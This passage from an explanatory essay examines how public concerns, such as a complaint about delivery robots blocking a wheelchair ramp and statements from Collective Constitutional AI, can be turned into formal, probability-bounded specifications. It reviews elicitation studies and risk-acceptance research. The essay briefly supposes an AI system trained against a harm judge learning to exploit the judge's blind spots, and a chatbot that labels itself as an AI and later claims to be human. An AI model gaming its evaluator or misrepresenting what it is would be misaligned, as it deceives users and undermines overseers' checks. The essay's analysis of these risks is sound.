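Someone also has to apply the 107 criteria. Language models could do it cheaply, but the Collective Intelligence Project has warned that they are individually fragile as judges and prone to biased results. For 2026, it planned tests of whether AI systems are truthful and impartial, based on expert constraints and public deliberation. Truthfulness about braking distances would be easy enough to test this way, but tests of impartiality will presumably have the same problem with judges.

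### Eight statements from the public

The statements in *Collective Constitutional AI* are a good test of how much of this material a machine could check, because Huang and colleagues published the original wording. Participants wrote the eight below without formal logic in mind.

| What the participant wrote | Could a machine check it? | What the researchers turned it into |
|---|---|---|
| "The AI should always identify itself as AI immediately." | Yes, from the text | Part of "most identifies that the response is coming from an AI" |
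| "The AI should present a warning perhaps to always do outside research" (and so on) | Yes, from the text | Part of "most encourages the user to look to other sources" |
| "The ai should give clear and concise answers" | "Concise" yes, "clear" only with a judge | Part of "most easily understandable", with "clear and concise" kept |
| "The AI should report illegal activity" | The report yes, the illegality only with a judge | Nothing, because moderators removed it |
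| "AI should not encourage racism" | Only with a judge | Part of "least encourages racism or sexism" |
| "AI should not show others how to harm themselves" | Only with a judge | One of the two flat bans |
| "The AI should help communities flourish together" | No | Part of "helps communities flourish together" |
| "The AI should always know it is an AI." | No | Part of the principle on identifying as an AI |

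**Identifying itself as an AI.** This one translates almost word for word:

G ( first → label )

Here "first" is true when the chatbot sends its first message in a conversation, and "label" is true when that message contains the words "I am an AI". A program can search the log for those words. Better still, ordinary software can add the sentence before the message leaves the server, and a verifier could prove, without analysing the neural network, that these few lines of code do so. A chatbot could still satisfy the rule by opening with the label and then claim to be human ten messages later. The participant may also have meant that the AI should identify itself as soon as somebody asks.

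**A warning to check other sources.** The same method works, since software can attach a fixed warning to every reply. The word "perhaps" leaves open whether the writer wanted the warning every time. If it appeared under every recipe and spelling correction, most people would soon stop reading it, so the rule would achieve very little even if it were always followed.

A machine could check the "concise" part of "clear and concise answers" against a limit of, say, 150 words. Clarity depends on the reader, and a 40-word answer full of jargon would pass the word limit. A judge could estimate whether a typical adult would understand the answer, but someone would have to decide who counts as a typical adult.

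The statement about reporting illegal activity has the same logical form as the ramp rule, since whenever there is illegal activity, a report must eventually follow. A program can easily check whether a report went out. Detecting the illegal activity is much harder, because the system has to decide from a conversation whether somebody is breaking the law, and laws vary between countries. Suppose one conversation in 1,000 involves a real crime, and a classifier is right 99% of the time. Out of a million conversations, it would correctly report about 990 and wrongly report about 9,990. The moderators removed the statement because a chatbot had no way to report anything. That reason no longer holds for an AI agent that can send email, so a similar consultation today would have to consider the statement on its merits.

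**Encouraging racism.** A list of banned words would flag a history teacher's request for an example of 1930s propaganda and miss a polite essay arguing that some races are less intelligent. Whether a text encourages racism depends on what it means and who is reading it, so a person or a model has to decide.

A judge checking whether an AI system shows people how to harm themselves would have to guess why the user is asking, and would sometimes be wrong. For example, stating the largest safe dose of a painkiller protects one reader but could endanger another.

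A formal rule can include a judge, as the ramp rule does when a neural network decides whether a wheelchair is near. For a judge that scores harm, the formula might be "the harm score is always below 0.1". But a proof of that formula only shows that the judge never gives a high score. Goodhart's law applies here too, because a system trained hard against one judge will tend to find the harms that judge misses.

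**Helping communities flourish.** No single conversation could show whether an AI does this, because the goal concerns many people over several years, compared with what would have happened without the AI. A researcher could track something related, such as how many people volunteer locally, but would be choosing a new goal on the participant's behalf. The original goal is close to level 7 on Dalrymple and colleagues' scale.

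Whether a model knows that it is an AI depends on its internal state, and a log contains only what the model did. A chatbot playing a medieval king at the user's request might still "know" that it is an AI. One could test whether it drops the role when a user sincerely asks whether it is an AI. That is a sensible rule, but it isn't what the participant wrote.

On a generous count, about five of the 75 final principles depend on a feature that a program could look for in a chatbot's text without much judgement, such as a request for clarification or a reference to other sources. The others need a judge or state an aim.

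### Why the statements came out so general

Part of the reason is how the organisers asked. They invited people to help pick rules so that the AI would behave "in line with the public's values". They also provided 21 example statements, such as "The AI should be as helpful to the user as possible", because pilot participants who saw no examples had been confused and had proposed things out of scope. People mostly wrote more statements of the same kind. Huang and colleagues suggest that templates, specific questions or judgements on particular cases might produce more precise material. They also suggest that people who agree on a principle may disagree on how to apply it.

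Selecting for agreement across groups could also favour vague statements, but the evidence for this is mixed. One rejected statement, "AI should be an ordained minister", would be the easiest of all to check. But two others, on whether the common good or individual liberty should come first, are as general as any that were accepted.

The type of machine probably matters most. A delivery robot's effects are largely physical, so a complaint about one usually mentions a place, an object and a person who couldn't get past. A chatbot produces text, and people mostly worry about what the text means. The ramp complaint has some vague words, but it is more precise than nearly everything in the public constitution. AI agents may be more like robots in this respect, since they make payments, send messages and delete files, all of which leave a record.

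A vague statement can also become precise if someone narrows it. "AI should never control humans" could become "The AI may not lock a door or move money without a named person's approval." A program could check that if it has a record of approvals. But no participant wrote or voted for the narrower sentence, and some who agreed with the original might think it misses their concern.

### The project that aims at formal specifications

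The AI & Democracy Foundation, one of ARIA's six teams, says on its website that its Deliberative Safety Specifications project will "design and coordinate" deliberative processes "for defining formal safety specifications for advanced AI systems". As of early October 2026, the project appears to have published no formal specification. ARIA's call offered up to 18 months of funding, so a contract that began in early 2025 would have ended by now, and a report may be coming.

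The foundation's *Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2025) proposes "Democracy Levels" for judging how democratic a decision about AI is, and describes Meta's forums and Collective Constitutional AI as promising first steps. The levels would help with Farrell's complaint that panels have no power. They are less useful for making public input precise, because a public with full control over an AI company could still ask for an AI that is "good oriented", as one of Anthropic's participants did.

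Another of the foundation's projects, Case Law for AI, may be more useful to someone writing a specification. It explores whether public input could work like court judgments, with people deciding particular cases that then guide later ones. A panel could rule that a robot with one wheel on the ramp was blocking it, and that a robot waiting a metre to the side was not, without having to define "block". OpenAI's rankings are already a collection of this kind, although nobody has to follow them. A verifier would still need a rule for situations unlike any earlier case, such as a robot that has tipped over across the ramp and cannot move.

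## How can a vague concern be made precise by asking questions?

A panel that decides particular cases, such as whether a robot with one wheel on the ramp is blocking it, can only decide the cases it is given. To choose those cases well, the organisers need to know where a complaint is unclear, which is hard to notice when they think they understand it. Kamsties, Berry and Paech (2001) warn that customers and software developers can disagree about what a requirement means without realising it.

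### Five ways a sentence can be unclear

*From Contract Drafting to Software Specification* (Berry, Kamsties and Krieger, 2003), a handbook for engineers and lawyers, collects dozens of sentences that look clear but aren't. Some contain a word with several meanings, like "bank", which can be a lender or the side of a river. In the ramp complaint, "block" could mean that a robot is standing on the ramp or that it leaves people too little room to reach the ramp.

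Words such as "all" and "never" can make a sentence ambiguous when it is unclear how much of the sentence they cover. "All linguists prefer a theory" could mean that they all prefer the same theory or that each prefers a different one. Similarly, does "the delivery robots should never block the ramp" apply to each robot separately or to the robots as a group? Two robots could each block half of the ramp, so that together they close it even though neither does so alone.

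It can also be unclear what a word or phrase refers to. In "The trucks shall treat the roads before they freeze", "they" could grammatically refer to the trucks or the roads. Emily Ackerman's "the ramp" might mean the one on Forbes Avenue or any ramp in the city.

A vague word has borderline cases. A man 1.8 metres tall is neither clearly tall nor clearly not tall, and no research will settle it. "Needs" is vague in the same way. A wheelchair user two metres from the ramp needs it and one two kilometres away doesn't, but there is no obvious line between them. An engineer can choose a cutoff distance, but Berry and colleagues point out that we are then left wondering whether it captures what mattered.

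Finally, people leave out exceptions. According to a University of Waterloo page on Berry and Kamsties's research, Rupp and Goetz observed that many requirements containing "never", "always" or "all" are dangerous because they are usually not true. The dangerous ones describe how the world is, rather than how it should be. The ramp complaint is about how things should be, but it probably relies on descriptions such as "wheelchair users always approach from the pavement", which was not true of Ackerman, who was coming from the road.

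The handbook discusses a requirement to shut off some pumps if the water level "remains above 100 meters for more than 4 seconds". The level varies all the time, so "remains above" could refer to the mean level over the four seconds, the median, the root mean square (an average that gives more weight to high values) or the minimum. The engineers assumed the minimum without noticing that they had a choice. But the tank had waves in it, so a single trough below 100 metres was enough to keep the pumps running while the water was dangerously high. Berry and colleagues admit that they missed the ambiguity too, because nobody had told them about the waves.

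A clarifying question would have fixed this, but only somebody who knew about the waves would have thought to ask it.

### Four readings of the ramp sentence

Here are four things that a person might mean by the complaint about the robots.

- Give way: a robot may be on the ramp when a wheelchair user arrives, but it must leave within five seconds. This is the rule written in temporal logic at the start.
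- Clear on arrival: the ramp must already be clear when the wheelchair user reaches it.
- Clear approach: the ramp and the pavement leading to it must both be clear by then.
- No stopping: no robot may ever stop on the ramp, because somebody might need it at any moment.

The readings differ on what counts as blocking (the ramp or the way to it), on when someone "needs" the ramp (on arrival or at all times), and on whether "never" allows a few seconds' delay. Asking residents which reading they meant would not work very well, because most people would have to read the list twice. It is easier to describe a situation and ask whether it is acceptable. A distinguishing scenario is a concrete situation that one reading allows and another forbids.

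| Scenario | Give way | Clear on arrival | Clear approach | No stopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late robot: one has stopped on the ramp when she arrives, and leaves three seconds later | allows | forbids | forbids | forbids |
| Queue: robots wait beside an empty ramp and she can't get past them | allows | allows | forbids | allows |
| Night stop: a robot stops on the ramp at 3 a.m. and nobody comes | allows | allows | allows | forbids |

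These three scenarios are enough to distinguish all six pairs. The late robot separates "give way" from each of the others. The queue separates "clear approach" from both "clear on arrival" and "no stopping", and the night stop separates "clear on arrival" from "no stopping".

### How a machine picks the next question

A program can automate this questioning. A language model turns the complaint into several formal versions. A solver, a program that searches for situations satisfying a formula, then looks for a sequence of events that one version allows and another forbids. The language model describes that sequence in ordinary words, and the person says whether it would be acceptable. The program discards every version that contradicts the answer, and repeats the process until one version is left or the solver can find no more differences between those that remain.

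Usually there are several scenarios to choose from, so the program needs a way to compare them. The standard measure is expected information gain, which the statistician Dennis Lindley proposed in the 1950s for choosing experiments:

EIG(q) = H(θ) − Σ p(y | q) · H(θ | y, q)

Here q is a question, y is a possible answer, and θ is the reading the person has in mind. H is the entropy, −Σ p log₂ p, which measures uncertainty in bits, where p is the probability of each reading. The sum in the main formula runs over the possible answers and gives the average uncertainty left after the person answers, so EIG is the uncertainty the question is expected to remove. The program asks the question with the highest EIG.

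Suppose the person might or might not make an exception for a robot that has broken down. Each of the four readings then has two versions, which makes eight. If all eight are equally likely, the entropy is log₂ 8 = 3 bits. We can then ask the person, "A robot's battery dies on the ramp and it sits there for an hour while she waits. Has it broken the rule?" The answer is yes under four versions and no under the other four, so either answer leaves four equally likely versions and reduces the entropy by 1 bit, to 2 bits.

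A yes/no question gives at most 1 bit of information, so settling 3 bits takes at least three questions. Three are enough if each one halves the number of remaining versions, from eight to four to two to one. A question that asks about only one of the eight versions gives about 0.54 bits on average, because the answer usually rules out just that one.

The most informative questions can be strange. After the battery question, four readings remain, and each scenario in the table separates one of them from the other three, which yields 0.81 bits. To split them evenly, the program would have to combine the night stop with the queue: "A robot stops on the empty ramp at 3 a.m., and that afternoon others queue beside it and shut her out. Was that day acceptable?" This question yields a full bit but would confuse nearly everyone. Asking about the scenarios one at a time takes 2.25 questions on average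 instead of 2, but the small increase seems worthwhile because people can follow the questions.

People also make mistakes. If a person misreads one scenario in ten, a question that splits the possibilities evenly provides only 0.53 bits of information, so collecting 3 bits takes at least six questions.

The calculation also covers only the readings on the list. If the language model doesn't list robots queuing beside the ramp, the program will settle on "clear on arrival" for somebody who meant "clear approach", and all of that person's answers will be consistent with it. For the pumps, a list containing only the mean and the median would have led to a precise rule but left out the reading that Berry and colleagues think the waves required. The formula doesn't cover open questions such as "Is there anything else about this crossing that bothers you?", but they can add a reading to the list.

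### What happened when models questioned people

*Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (Li, Tamkin and colleagues, 2023) popularised the idea of having a language model make up its own questions to learn what a person wants, under the name generative active task elicitation. The study had 388 participants and covered three subjects: which articles a person would like to read, when it is ethical to steal a loaf of bread, and which email addresses a website should accept. GPT-4 questioned some participants for five minutes, using invented examples, yes/no questions or open-ended questions, and then predicted how each person would judge new cases. Other participants wrote a paragraph about their preferences, and GPT-4 made its predictions from that.

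Asking questions worked better than having participants write a paragraph in six of ten comparisons, or seven of ten when speed also counted. Yes/no questions did better than the paragraph in every subject, although the study was too small to confirm this for the bread subject. Participants found answering questions no more tiring than writing, and often less tiring.

On email addresses, GPT-4 did slightly worse with people's written paragraphs than with no information. This may be noise, but some people also contradicted their own rules. One wrote that an address should end in .com or .co.uk, then accepted one ending in .edu. A city that asked residents to write their own rule for robots should expect some of them to contradict it too.

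In *Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Language Models* (Handa, Gal and colleagues, 2024), GPT-4 listed ten features that might matter in a news article, such as whether it discusses science. A separate program then used expected information gain to choose which two kinds of article participants should compare next. About 40 participants tried each method, then chose between two New York Times articles 15 times. The program's questions led to better predictions of these choices than the comparisons GPT-4 came up with. But in one test GPT-4's open-ended questions did far better than either. This makes sense, because a choice between two options gives at most one bit of information, and a sentence can give much more.

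Both studies tested taste and opinion, and the models are now old. Neither produced a formal requirement.

Laypeople writing about software are a bit closer to the robot case. In *If You Had to Pitch Your Ideal Software*, Stadler, Katins and colleagues (2025) asked 30 laypeople and 30 user-experience professionals to write a user scenario, a short account of someone's work, their difficulties and what they want from a new system. Some used one of two versions of an AI assistant that asked about missing information. Two researchers then scored each text out of 100.

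Laypeople wrote 14 of the 25 best scenarios, 12 of them with the assistant. Overall, laypeople's and professionals' scores did not differ significantly. The simpler version of the assistant raised scores by about 17 points compared with no assistant, while the version that had seen examples of good scenarios made no clear difference. The weakest texts were mostly lists of wishes that didn't explain the problem behind them. One layperson without the assistant asked for software that "has no bugs", much as someone might ask for considerate robots.

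The comparison with professionals isn't quite fair, because laypeople described their own jobs while professionals had to write about someone else. The scores measured how clear and useful a text was to a reader, but nobody checked with the writers whether it described what they needed.

### Does clarification lead to better formal requirements?

*Eliciting Specifications* (Allaham, Vempaty and colleagues, October 2026) is the most direct test of whether asking questions first improves the formal specification. It used 189 programming tasks from a benchmark called Verina. For each task, a model was asked to write a specification in Lean, a language for writing programs and proofs that a computer can check. The specification had a precondition, which defines the inputs the program may receive, and a postcondition, which defines what its output must be like. It passed if it was valid Lean and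 met the benchmark's tests for soundness (allowing only the intended behaviour) and completeness (allowing all of it).

In the baseline, a model wrote Lean directly from the task description. In the other condition, Claude Sonnet 4.6 first looked for unresolved decisions and asked up to three or up to ten questions about them. It then wrote a clearer English description for the model that would write the Lean. A separate call to Claude Sonnet 4.6 played the developer and answered the questions.

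| Model that wrote the Lean | No questions | Up to 3 questions | Up to 10 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 59.3% | 65.6% | 65.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 59.8% | 64.6% | 64.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 63.5% | 64.0% | 60.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, which also asked and answered | 60.3% | 57.7% | 56.1% |

The largest gain was 6.3 points, with GPT-5.6 and three questions allowed. In that test, 24 tasks went from failing to passing and 12 went from passing to failing, a net gain of 12 tasks. The 95% interval for the gain runs from about zero to 12.7 points, and the intervals for the other three results include both gains and losses. When one model did every job, the score fell by 2.6 points with three questions and by 4.2 with ten, but these drops could also be due to chance.

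Allowing more questions did not raise the total for any of the four models. The model rarely used all ten questions and asked about seven on average. With the larger allowance, GPT-5.6 passed four more advanced tasks but four fewer basic ones. Claude Sonnet 5 passed ten fewer advanced tasks with up to ten questions than with none.

The losses were mostly in the postconditions. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 did everything, its Lean was valid in 162 tasks without questions and in 147 with up to three. Among the valid specifications, the share that passed rose from 70% to 74%. One explanation is that the extra detail was correct but harder to write in Lean. However, the valid specifications in the two conditions came from different sets of tasks, so the percentages aren't directly comparable.

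The simulated developer could see the answer, because its instructions included the reference specification and the test inputs. It was allowed to describe them in English but not to give code. In one task, finding the longest beginning that two lists of characters share, the questioner asked how many conditions the postcondition should have, and the simulated developer listed five. No real person has this information in their head, least of all a resident with a complaint about a robot. The answer also didn't correct a known error. The original specification had counted as a failure because the benchmark's tools couldn't determine whether it was right, and they could determine this for the new wording.

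The study measures how much information gets from a source that knows everything into a formal specification. It is not evidence about real people, as Allaham and colleagues say. They also did not compare the model's questions with fixed or generic ones, so it is unknown whether choosing questions carefully made any difference. The result is still useful for the robots. If a third of the specifications fail even when the person answering knows everything, better interviews with residents are unlikely to be enough.

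### Questions can plant answers

In the study of laypeople and professionals, Stadler and colleagues compared the assistant's suggestions with what people wrote next. Of the 40 people who had the assistant, 31 wrote passages that followed directly from a suggestion, 105 in total. Some began their paragraphs with "Okay" or "Yes", as if in conversation. One suggestion asked a participant to imagine an ideal platform that combined project management, communication and design review. Someone who then describes such a platform may have already wanted it, or may just be answering politely.

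Li and colleagues looked for this effect and didn't find it. People questioned by GPT-4 judged the test cases much like people who had only written a paragraph. But each method had just 20 to 30 participants per subject, so the study could easily have missed a shift of ten percentage points on a single case.

It is also hard to say what counts as planting a concern. A resident who has never thought about robots queuing beside a ramp may object as soon as a chatbot describes it. Li and colleagues list raising considerations that people had not anticipated as an advantage of their method. This is an advantage for finding hazards, provided the organisers don't later report that residents were already worried about queues. They can ask the open question first and record the answers before the chatbot describes anything.

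Questions about numbers need more care, because asking "Is five seconds soon enough?" makes five seconds sound normal. A better design would show different residents a robot that leaves after three, eight or twenty seconds, and see where their answers change from yes to no.

Each answer also has to be recorded with its question. One layperson's scenario contained the line "it should be weekly, prioritized to members outside of my team", which makes sense only next to the suggestion that prompted it. An engineer who reads only "yes, five seconds is fine" can't tell whether the resident meant a robot on the ramp or beside it.

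### Questions can also tire people

A program that keeps looking for remaining uncertainty will keep finding it. The assistant in Stadler and colleagues' study could also estimate how complete a scenario was, and some people took 100% as a target. It suggested additions but never cuts. One professional followed its suggestions until the text reached the character limit, and the result was the lowest-rated of all 60.

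Little is known about how long ordinary residents would tolerate this kind of questioning. The participants in these experiments are paid, and many are used to chatbots. In *Is That Clear?* (2026), an experiment on clarifying questions, 147 of the 180 participants used generative AI at least once a week. The median participant took 17 minutes to complete three scenarios.

A city with a list of 400 hazards and three questions about each would need 1,200 answers. At two answers a minute, that would take one person ten hours, or 100 people six minutes each. Sharing the work makes it manageable, but then each question is decided by only one resident.

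That is reasonable when Ackerman is answering and the purpose is to find out what Ackerman meant, but not when ten wheelchair users have made the same complaint and mean different things by it. Suppose six of them want the ramp clear on arrival and four would accept a wait of five seconds. More questions won't make them agree, because nobody has misunderstood anything, and a panel would have to weigh the two rules.

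Some engineers would rather leave such a conflict unresolved for a while. Berry and colleagues quote the computer scientist Joseph Goguen, who thought that ambiguity helps early on because it doesn't force people to resolve conflicts too soon. He added that large government projects commonly use deliberate ambiguity to avoid disputes. Writing a formula requires a decision, because the formula must either allow or forbid the robot that leaves after three seconds.

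## Can members of the public say how much risk is acceptable?

Suppose the panel and the engineers have agreed that a robot gets five seconds to leave the ramp. The complaint still contains the word "never", and no robot on a real street can meet the five-second limit every time. A battery can die at second three, a wheel can jam, or a teenager can shove a robot back onto the slope. If "never" is taken literally, a city can comply only by having no robots.

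Some residents want exactly that. Everyone else has to tolerate some failures, and somebody has to decide how many.

Rules about software can keep the word "never". For example, a verifier could prove that the control program never plans a stop on a ramp. But the complaint was about where the robots end up, which also depends on their batteries, their wheels and what people do to them.

### The ramp rule with a number in it

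With a probability bound, the rule looks like this:

P≤p [ F ( near ∧ G≤5 blocked ) ]

The part in square brackets describes a failure in which a wheelchair user is near the ramp at some moment and the ramp stays blocked throughout the next five seconds. P≤p requires the probability of this failure to be at most p per encounter, meaning one approach by one wheelchair user to one ramp.

To find p, start with a yearly risk. Say that people will accept a 1 in 10,000 chance per person per year, and that a wheelchair user comes to a ramp 500 times a year. Then p is 0.0001 ÷ 500, or 0.0000002, which is 2 in 10 million per encounter. (The exact equation is 1 − (1 − p)⁵⁰⁰ = 0.0001, but for risks this small plain division gives the same answer.)

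Regulators use figures like 1 in 10,000 for deaths, but a blocked ramp is usually a nuisance that only occasionally leaves someone in front of a car. If one blocked ramp in 1,000 leads to a death, the robots can block ramps 1,000 times as often and still meet the same yearly limit on deaths. The value of p then becomes 1 in 5,000, and each wheelchair user would meet a blocked ramp about once in ten years. The number in the formula therefore combines a value judgement (1 in 10,000) with a factual estimate (1 in 1,000), and someone who reads only the formula can't see either.

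The choice also affects how long a city would need to check that a system meets the limit. To be 95% sure that a failure rate is below a limit, you need to see no failures in a number of trials equal to about 3 divided by that limit. For a limit of 2 in 10 million, that is 15 million encounters, which would take a city with 3,000 wheelchair users ten years. For 1 in 5,000, it is 15,000 encounters, which would take about four days if someone records them.

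The same risk can also sound very different depending on how it is expressed. A yearly chance of death of 1 in 10,000 is 1 in 5 million per ramp, about 1 in 200 over 50 years, and roughly one death every three years among those 3,000 people. I doubt many residents who accept the first figure would accept the last.

### Reading the answer off people's behaviour

In 1969 Chauncey Starr, an engineering dean at the University of California, Los Angeles, tried to estimate how much risk people accept without asking them. He compared the death rates of various activities with the monetary value of their benefits, assuming that a society's past behaviour shows which trade-offs between risk and benefit it will accept. People seemed to accept voluntary risks roughly 1,000 times as great as those imposed on them. They also seemed to judge other risks against the death rate from disease. Acceptable risk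 seemed to rise with the cube of the benefit, so an activity with twice the benefit could be eight times as dangerous and still be acceptable.

Otway and Cohen (1975), in *Revealed Preferences*, fitted curves to Starr's data and got different results. For voluntary activities, risk rose with the benefit to the power 1.8, so doubling the benefit multiplies the acceptable risk by about 3.5. Starr had only four points for involuntary activities, and he had put one of them, natural hazards, at an arbitrary place on the chart because it had no benefit. Without that point, involuntary risk rises with roughly the sixth power of the benefit, so doubling the benefit multiplies the acceptable risk by about 64. The two curves also cross, so there is no fixed factor of 1,000 between voluntary and involuntary risk.

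The inputs are also uncertain. Starr valued electricity at about $1,000 per American per year by estimating how much national income would be lost without it. Otway and Cohen used utilities' sales instead and got about $100. They concluded that simple laws relating risk to benefit probably don't exist, but noted that Starr had qualified his results and that others had quoted them without the qualifications.

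Even with perfect data, the method counts people as accepting a risk when they have no alternative. By this reasoning, a wheelchair user who crosses a street full of delivery robots every morning accepts the risk they pose, though she may have no other way to get to work.

### Asking them instead

In 1978, Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and colleagues asked 76 members of the League of Women Voters about the risks of 30 activities and technologies, from swimming to nuclear power. The respondents mostly thought the current risks were too high. *What makes risk acceptable* (Fox-Glassman and Weber, 2016) repeated the study with 75 American online workers, and its results show fairly well what people can and can't answer.

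Some participants ranked the 30 items by the risk of dying and others ranked them by benefit. They gave the lowest item a 10 and scored the rest in proportion, so a 20 meant twice the risk or benefit. Everyone then said whether each item was too risky, acceptable as it was, or safer than it needed to be. Those who chose "too risky" completed the sentence "To be acceptable, it would have to be ____ times safer". Motor vehicles scored 50 for risk, and the people who had rated risk wanted them 7.9 times safer, so the acceptable risk level for motor vehicles was 50 ÷ 7.9, or about 6.

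After 35 years, a quite different group of people ranked the risks and benefits in much the same order as in 1978. The correlation with the 1978 order was 0.83 for risks and 0.91 for benefits.

The answers about how many times safer things should be did not replicate. In 1978 people wanted larger cuts in the risks they rated higher, but in the repeat that relationship was too weak to distinguish from chance. Handguns had the highest risk score, 77, yet people wanted them only about 1.1 times safer. Skiing scored 29, and the same people wanted it 12 times safer. The 1978 tendency for acceptable risk to rise somewhat with benefit also disappeared. Agreement between participants was low. On a scale where 1 means that everyone ranks the items in the same order, the answers on safety reached 0.21 among those who had rated risk and 0.28 among those who had rated benefit.

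The sample was small and the task was dull (about 90 minutes for $3), so I would not rely much on the skiing figure. Fox-Glassman and Weber also note that many of these risks really had fallen since 1978. But participants also read in the instructions, which were copied from the original study, that "This is a difficult, if not impossible, task." Even a perfect answer would be a ratio, and "four times safer" can only be converted into a value of p for the ramp rule if somebody knows how often robots block ramps now.

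### Two risks with the same number

In both studies, two factors explain most of people's sense of risk. The 1978 study called them dread risk and unknown risk. Dread risks have consequences that are catastrophic, probably fatal and frightening at a gut level. Unknown risks are new and have delayed effects that neither scientists nor the people exposed understand well.

In the repeat of the 1978 study, nuclear power, the standard example, averaged 5.3 out of 7 for dread and 2.2 for control. A control rating of 1 means that nobody exposed can protect themselves by skill or care. Motor vehicles kill far more people, but averaged 2.6 for dread and 4.4 for control. Dread influenced people's sense of risk more than it had in 1978, and was more closely related to whether they had chosen the risk and could control it.

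Delivery robots are new, and a wheelchair user did not choose them and can't control them. Based on these findings, she would want a lower limit on the risk of being trapped by a robot than on the risk of tipping over on a kerb she had decided to try. It seems reasonable to me to ask more of a company that imposes a risk than of oneself, though some would call that a bias. A formula can include this difference by using one value of p for people who ordered a delivery and a stricter one for passers-by, but an engineer who gets a single number for "risk of injury" has no reason to write two rules.

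### How regulators draw the line

In *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), Britain's Health and Safety Executive treats a yearly risk of death above 1 in 1,000 as intolerable for workers, and above 1 in 10,000 as intolerable for members of the public who have the risk imposed on them. It regards a risk below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. In between, a risk is tolerable only if the operator has reduced it as low as reasonably practicable, meaning that any further reduction would cost grossly more than it is worth.

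For the ramp, at 500 encounters a year, that makes a risk above 2 deaths in 10 million encounters intolerable and a risk below 2 in a billion broadly acceptable. The upper limit is 100 times the lower one, and the band between them is awkward to formalise. A robot with a risk of 1 death in 10 million encounters might comply this year but not next year, because a cheap new sensor has made a further reduction practicable. A verifier can check whether a robot meets a fixed p, but not whether a company should have bought the sensor.

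Yearly risk per person also doesn't show whether people die one at a time or many at once. Regulators of nuclear power and aviation therefore use F-N curves, which plot how often (F) accidents kill N or more people. These are the "societal risk curves" that ARIA wanted researchers to elicit and extend to high-stakes AI. A limit line on the chart gives the highest F allowed at each N. The Health and Safety Executive's best-known limit is that an accident killing 50 or more people should not happen at a major industrial site more than once in 5,000 years.

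Someone has to choose a slope to draw a line through a point. The simplest formula is F = C ÷ N, where C is 50 × 1/5,000, or 0.01. F = C ÷ N² is stricter about large accidents, and C is 0.5 if the line passes through the same point.

| Deaths in one accident | Limit with F = 0.01 ÷ N | Limit with F = 0.5 ÷ N² |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or more | once in 100 years | once in 2 years |
| 10 or more | once in 1,000 years | once in 200 years |
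| 50 or more | once in 5,000 years | once in 5,000 years |
| 100 or more | once in 10,000 years | once in 20,000 years |
| 1,000 or more | once in 100,000 years | once in 2 million years |

In the middle column N × F is always 0.01, so an accident that kills ten times as many people must be ten times rarer. In the right-hand column it must be a hundred times rarer. Whether one accident with 100 deaths is worse than 100 accidents with one death each is a moral question that people can consider without mathematics. A panel could answer it, and an engineer could derive the slope from the answer.

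A delivery robot will rarely kill two people at once, but the same chart works with other quantities on the bottom axis. N could be the number of ramps that robots block at the same time. A robot with a dead battery blocks one ramp, but a bad software update could leave robots blocking 200 during an evacuation.

### Four ways to ask

If you ask people directly for the highest yearly chance of being killed by a robot that they would accept, most will honestly say zero.

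A standard gamble measures the same thing by offering a choice. An interviewer asks you to imagine a hip injury that will hurt for the rest of your life, and an operation that will either cure it or kill you. The interviewer then changes the chance of death until you can't decide whether to have the operation. If that happens at 1 in 100, you rate the injury as one hundredth as bad as death, and an analyst can treat 100 such injuries as equivalent to one death.

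In a risk-risk trade-off, people compare two dangerous options. Suppose delivery robots replace some vans, and a few people die because robots block ramps, but vans kill fewer people than before. Researchers could ask respondents how many van deaths the robots would have to prevent for each death they cause. Someone who answers "three" gives a death caused by robots three times the weight of a death caused by vans. That ratio would capture the effects of dread and control better than a questionnaire about them.

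In a choice experiment, people choose between packages that differ in several respects, such as delivery time, price and blocked ramps per year. After each person has made a dozen choices, a statistical model estimates how many minutes or pence people would give up to avoid one blocked ramp. This method resembles real decisions most closely, but in a sample of ordinary customers it measures how much they would give up to protect somebody else.

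### Ten times the risk, nearly the same answer

All four methods work less well when probabilities are small. In *Willingness to Pay for Health Protection* (1999), James Hammitt and John Graham reviewed surveys of what people would pay to reduce risks to their health. In theory, if a reduction of 1 in 10,000 is worth £50 to you, a reduction of 10 in 10,000 should be worth nearly £500, as long as you can afford it. The amounts people said they would pay mostly rose by far less than that.

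This makes the later calculations unreliable. Suppose a group would pay £50 for the smaller reduction and £60 for one ten times larger. Dividing price by risk reduction gives £500,000 per death avoided for the smaller reduction and £60,000 for the larger. A city that used these figures to set p would get limits that differ by a factor of about eight, depending on which question the survey asked.

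Corso, Hammitt and Graham found in *Valuing Mortality-Risk Reduction* (2001) that when people saw risks as an array of dots, their answers were much closer to proportional to the size of the risk. Any consultation could afford to do the same. A risk of 2 in 10 million is harder to draw, because at 25,000 dots per page it would take 200 pages to include a single coloured dot.

A city can also check whether respondents are reacting to the number by showing a random half of them a rate of 1 in 5,000 and the rest 1 in 50,000, with everything else the same. If about the same share of each group accepts the rate it saw, the survey has measured how people feel about robots and shouldn't be used to set a threshold.

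### Demands on self-driving cars and on AI

Self-driving cars are the closest thing to a delivery robot that researchers have tested in this way. Liu, Yang and Xu (2019), in *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self-Driving Vehicles?*, found that people wanted them to be four to five times as safe as cars with human drivers. Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021), in a paper also called *How safe is safe enough?*, traced such demands partly to drivers overrating their own skill. Most drivers think they drive better than average, so a car as safe as the average driver seems to them less safe than driving themselves. People also distrust algorithms more than they distrust humans with the same record, and both biases proved hard to change.

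A wheelchair user might well compare the robot with the van drivers who park across ramps, rather than with her own skill at keeping ramps clear. The city can count how often vans block ramps and use that as a baseline. If vans block the ramp in one encounter in 1,000, a robot five times as good blocks it in one in 5,000.

There is no such baseline for AI in general, and the surveys so far are more useful for learning what people fear than for setting a limit. *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think* (Noetel, 2026) describes a 2025 survey of 933 Australians in which 94% expected AI systems to meet or exceed the safety standards of commercial aviation. Half would not accept even a 1% risk of catastrophe in return for solving climate change and adding 20 years to people's lives, and 80% would support a ten-year delay in advanced AI if it cut the risk of catastrophe from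 5% to 0.5%.

If the other half would accept a 1% chance of catastrophe for a big enough benefit, at least 44% of the sample would accept that risk and also wanted aviation-level safety. Noetel gives the risk of death on a commercial flight as 1 in 30 million. The two answers may be consistent, because only one of the questions offered a benefit in return for the risk. But someone who wanted a threshold from this survey could defend either 1 in 100 or 1 in 30 million, which differ by a factor of 300,000.

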